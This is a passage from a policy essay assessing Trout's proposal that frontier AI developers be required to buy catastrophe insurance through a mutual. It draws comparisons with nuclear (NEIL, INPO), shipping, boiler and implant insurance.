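The shipping cases show that a mutual insurer can still rely on a poor inspection. Trout's other conditions help explain why. The clubs insure thousands of ships, and the convention capped what the *Erika*'s club could lose. Allianz had one manufacturer to monitor, but its policy did not cover most of the women at risk.

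Trout's account fits boiler insurance less well. Many boiler owners were small businesses, and the Hartford company had shareholders and competitors. On Trout's account it should have made less effort than a mutual with a few large customers, yet inspection was central to its business, probably because a competent engineer could find most dangerous faults in a short visit. By contrast, TÜV's auditors visited PIP for ten years without examining what was inside the implants. Trout's account is therefore better at predicting how hard an insurer will try than whether its inspections will work. It also includes so many factors that it could explain almost any of these outcomes after the event.

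### A mandatory mutual for catastrophic risk

Trout proposes that governments require a few frontier developers to insure against specified catastrophes, with limits of about $2 billion or more. Policies could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure, even though insurers would normally prefer to. The insurer would need a high financial rating, and developers could not use a captive insurer that covered only its parent company.

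Trout argues against a broader requirement with limits of around $100 million because insurers would spread their attention over many customers, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait to learn about the risk from claims. Trout also argues that large developers would use their captives, the insurers they own.

Existing insurers might not sell the cover that Trout wants. After talking to some of them, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the limit a year for a few hundred million dollars of cover. They would probably refuse to provide much more than $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did with NEIL. If developers failed to form one, the government could make insurers cover them jointly through a pool, probably at a higher price.

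A mutual with so few members would need large commitments from each. After a bad year, NEIL can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium. For the South Texas plant, that limit was $47.85 million under its 2014 policy. Covering one $1.5 billion loss would take about 31 such payments. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed* reported in May 2024 that NEIL had never used this power. If five AI developers shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would owe $400 million. A company that can pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement could afford that, but a smaller competitor might not.

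The members would also have to share information about unreleased models with a body that their rivals partly control. Most nuclear operators had a local monopoly when they founded INPO, so they had little to lose by sharing what they knew, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. The developers could limit the problem by giving the mutual its own inspectors and showing rivals only a score, much as INPO keeps the details of each plant's evaluation from other operators.

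Shared liability may not be enough to make competitors cooperate. Trout notes that Congress made nuclear operators share the cost of large accidents in 1975, but the operators did not create an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. This delay is an argument for making AI insurance compulsory before a disaster, as Trout wants. It also suggests that a frightening accident may change behaviour more than the prospect of sharing its cost.

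A monopoly insurer could even slow safety improvements. In negligence cases, courts often judge a company by the normal practice of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry could reduce claims by keeping safety practices lax. Trout acknowledges this risk and prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took as much care as its competitors.

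Trout reports finishing the research before joining AIUC, which did not fund it. AIUC would benefit from wider acceptance of insurance as a way to make AI safer. However, Trout's preferred insurer would probably have a monopoly on catastrophic cover for frontier developers, which could shut AIUC out of that market.

### Whether the comparison survives rapid change

A boiler changes little in the five months after it passes an inspection, but an AI developer may replace its main model in that time. Engineers also knew how boilers exploded and ships corroded, while nobody has a complete list of the ways a frontier model could cause a disaster.

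Some older technologies were also unfamiliar when insurers first dealt with them. Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories (UL) when electricity was new, and American insurers agreed to cover nuclear plants in 1957 with almost no accident data. According to Trout, nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000.

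How impressive this is depends on what counts as serious. American plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. At the insurers' rate of one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, they should have had at least ten more accidents as bad as that one, but they have had none. Either the plants became much safer or the insurers' estimate was too high for accidents that bad. Insurers can stay in business with an estimate that is too high, but an AI developer whose premium is too high as a result may get no reward for being careful.

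Weil answers the problem of speed by pointing out that commercial liability policies usually last only a year and cover the whole company. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights, could trigger a new assessment before the year ends. Smaller updates would stay covered by the existing policy. This keeps the contract up to date, but the insurer still needs a test that works on the new model.

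Inspections can also fail when technology is changing slowly. The *Erika* was a steel ship with corroded tanks, and PIP's implants were an established product whose approved filling the company had replaced with another. Better inspections could have found both problems with existing methods. An insurer of AI developers can avoid the same mistakes by insisting on unannounced checks and access to records, however fast the technology changes.

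Dangers that nobody has thought to test for are a harder problem. Trout finds that insurers price rare disasters fairly well once they know what to look for, but were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures during Covid-19. Trout suggests regular exercises in which insurers and governments imagine new kinds of AI disaster. These could identify more dangers, but insurers would still have to guess how likely each one was.

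INPO has found that inspections every two years are too infrequent even for reactors, which change slowly. Since 2014 it has monitored plants' data between visits, and it now sends most American plants an updated assessment twice a quarter. An insurer of AI developers would need at least that much information.
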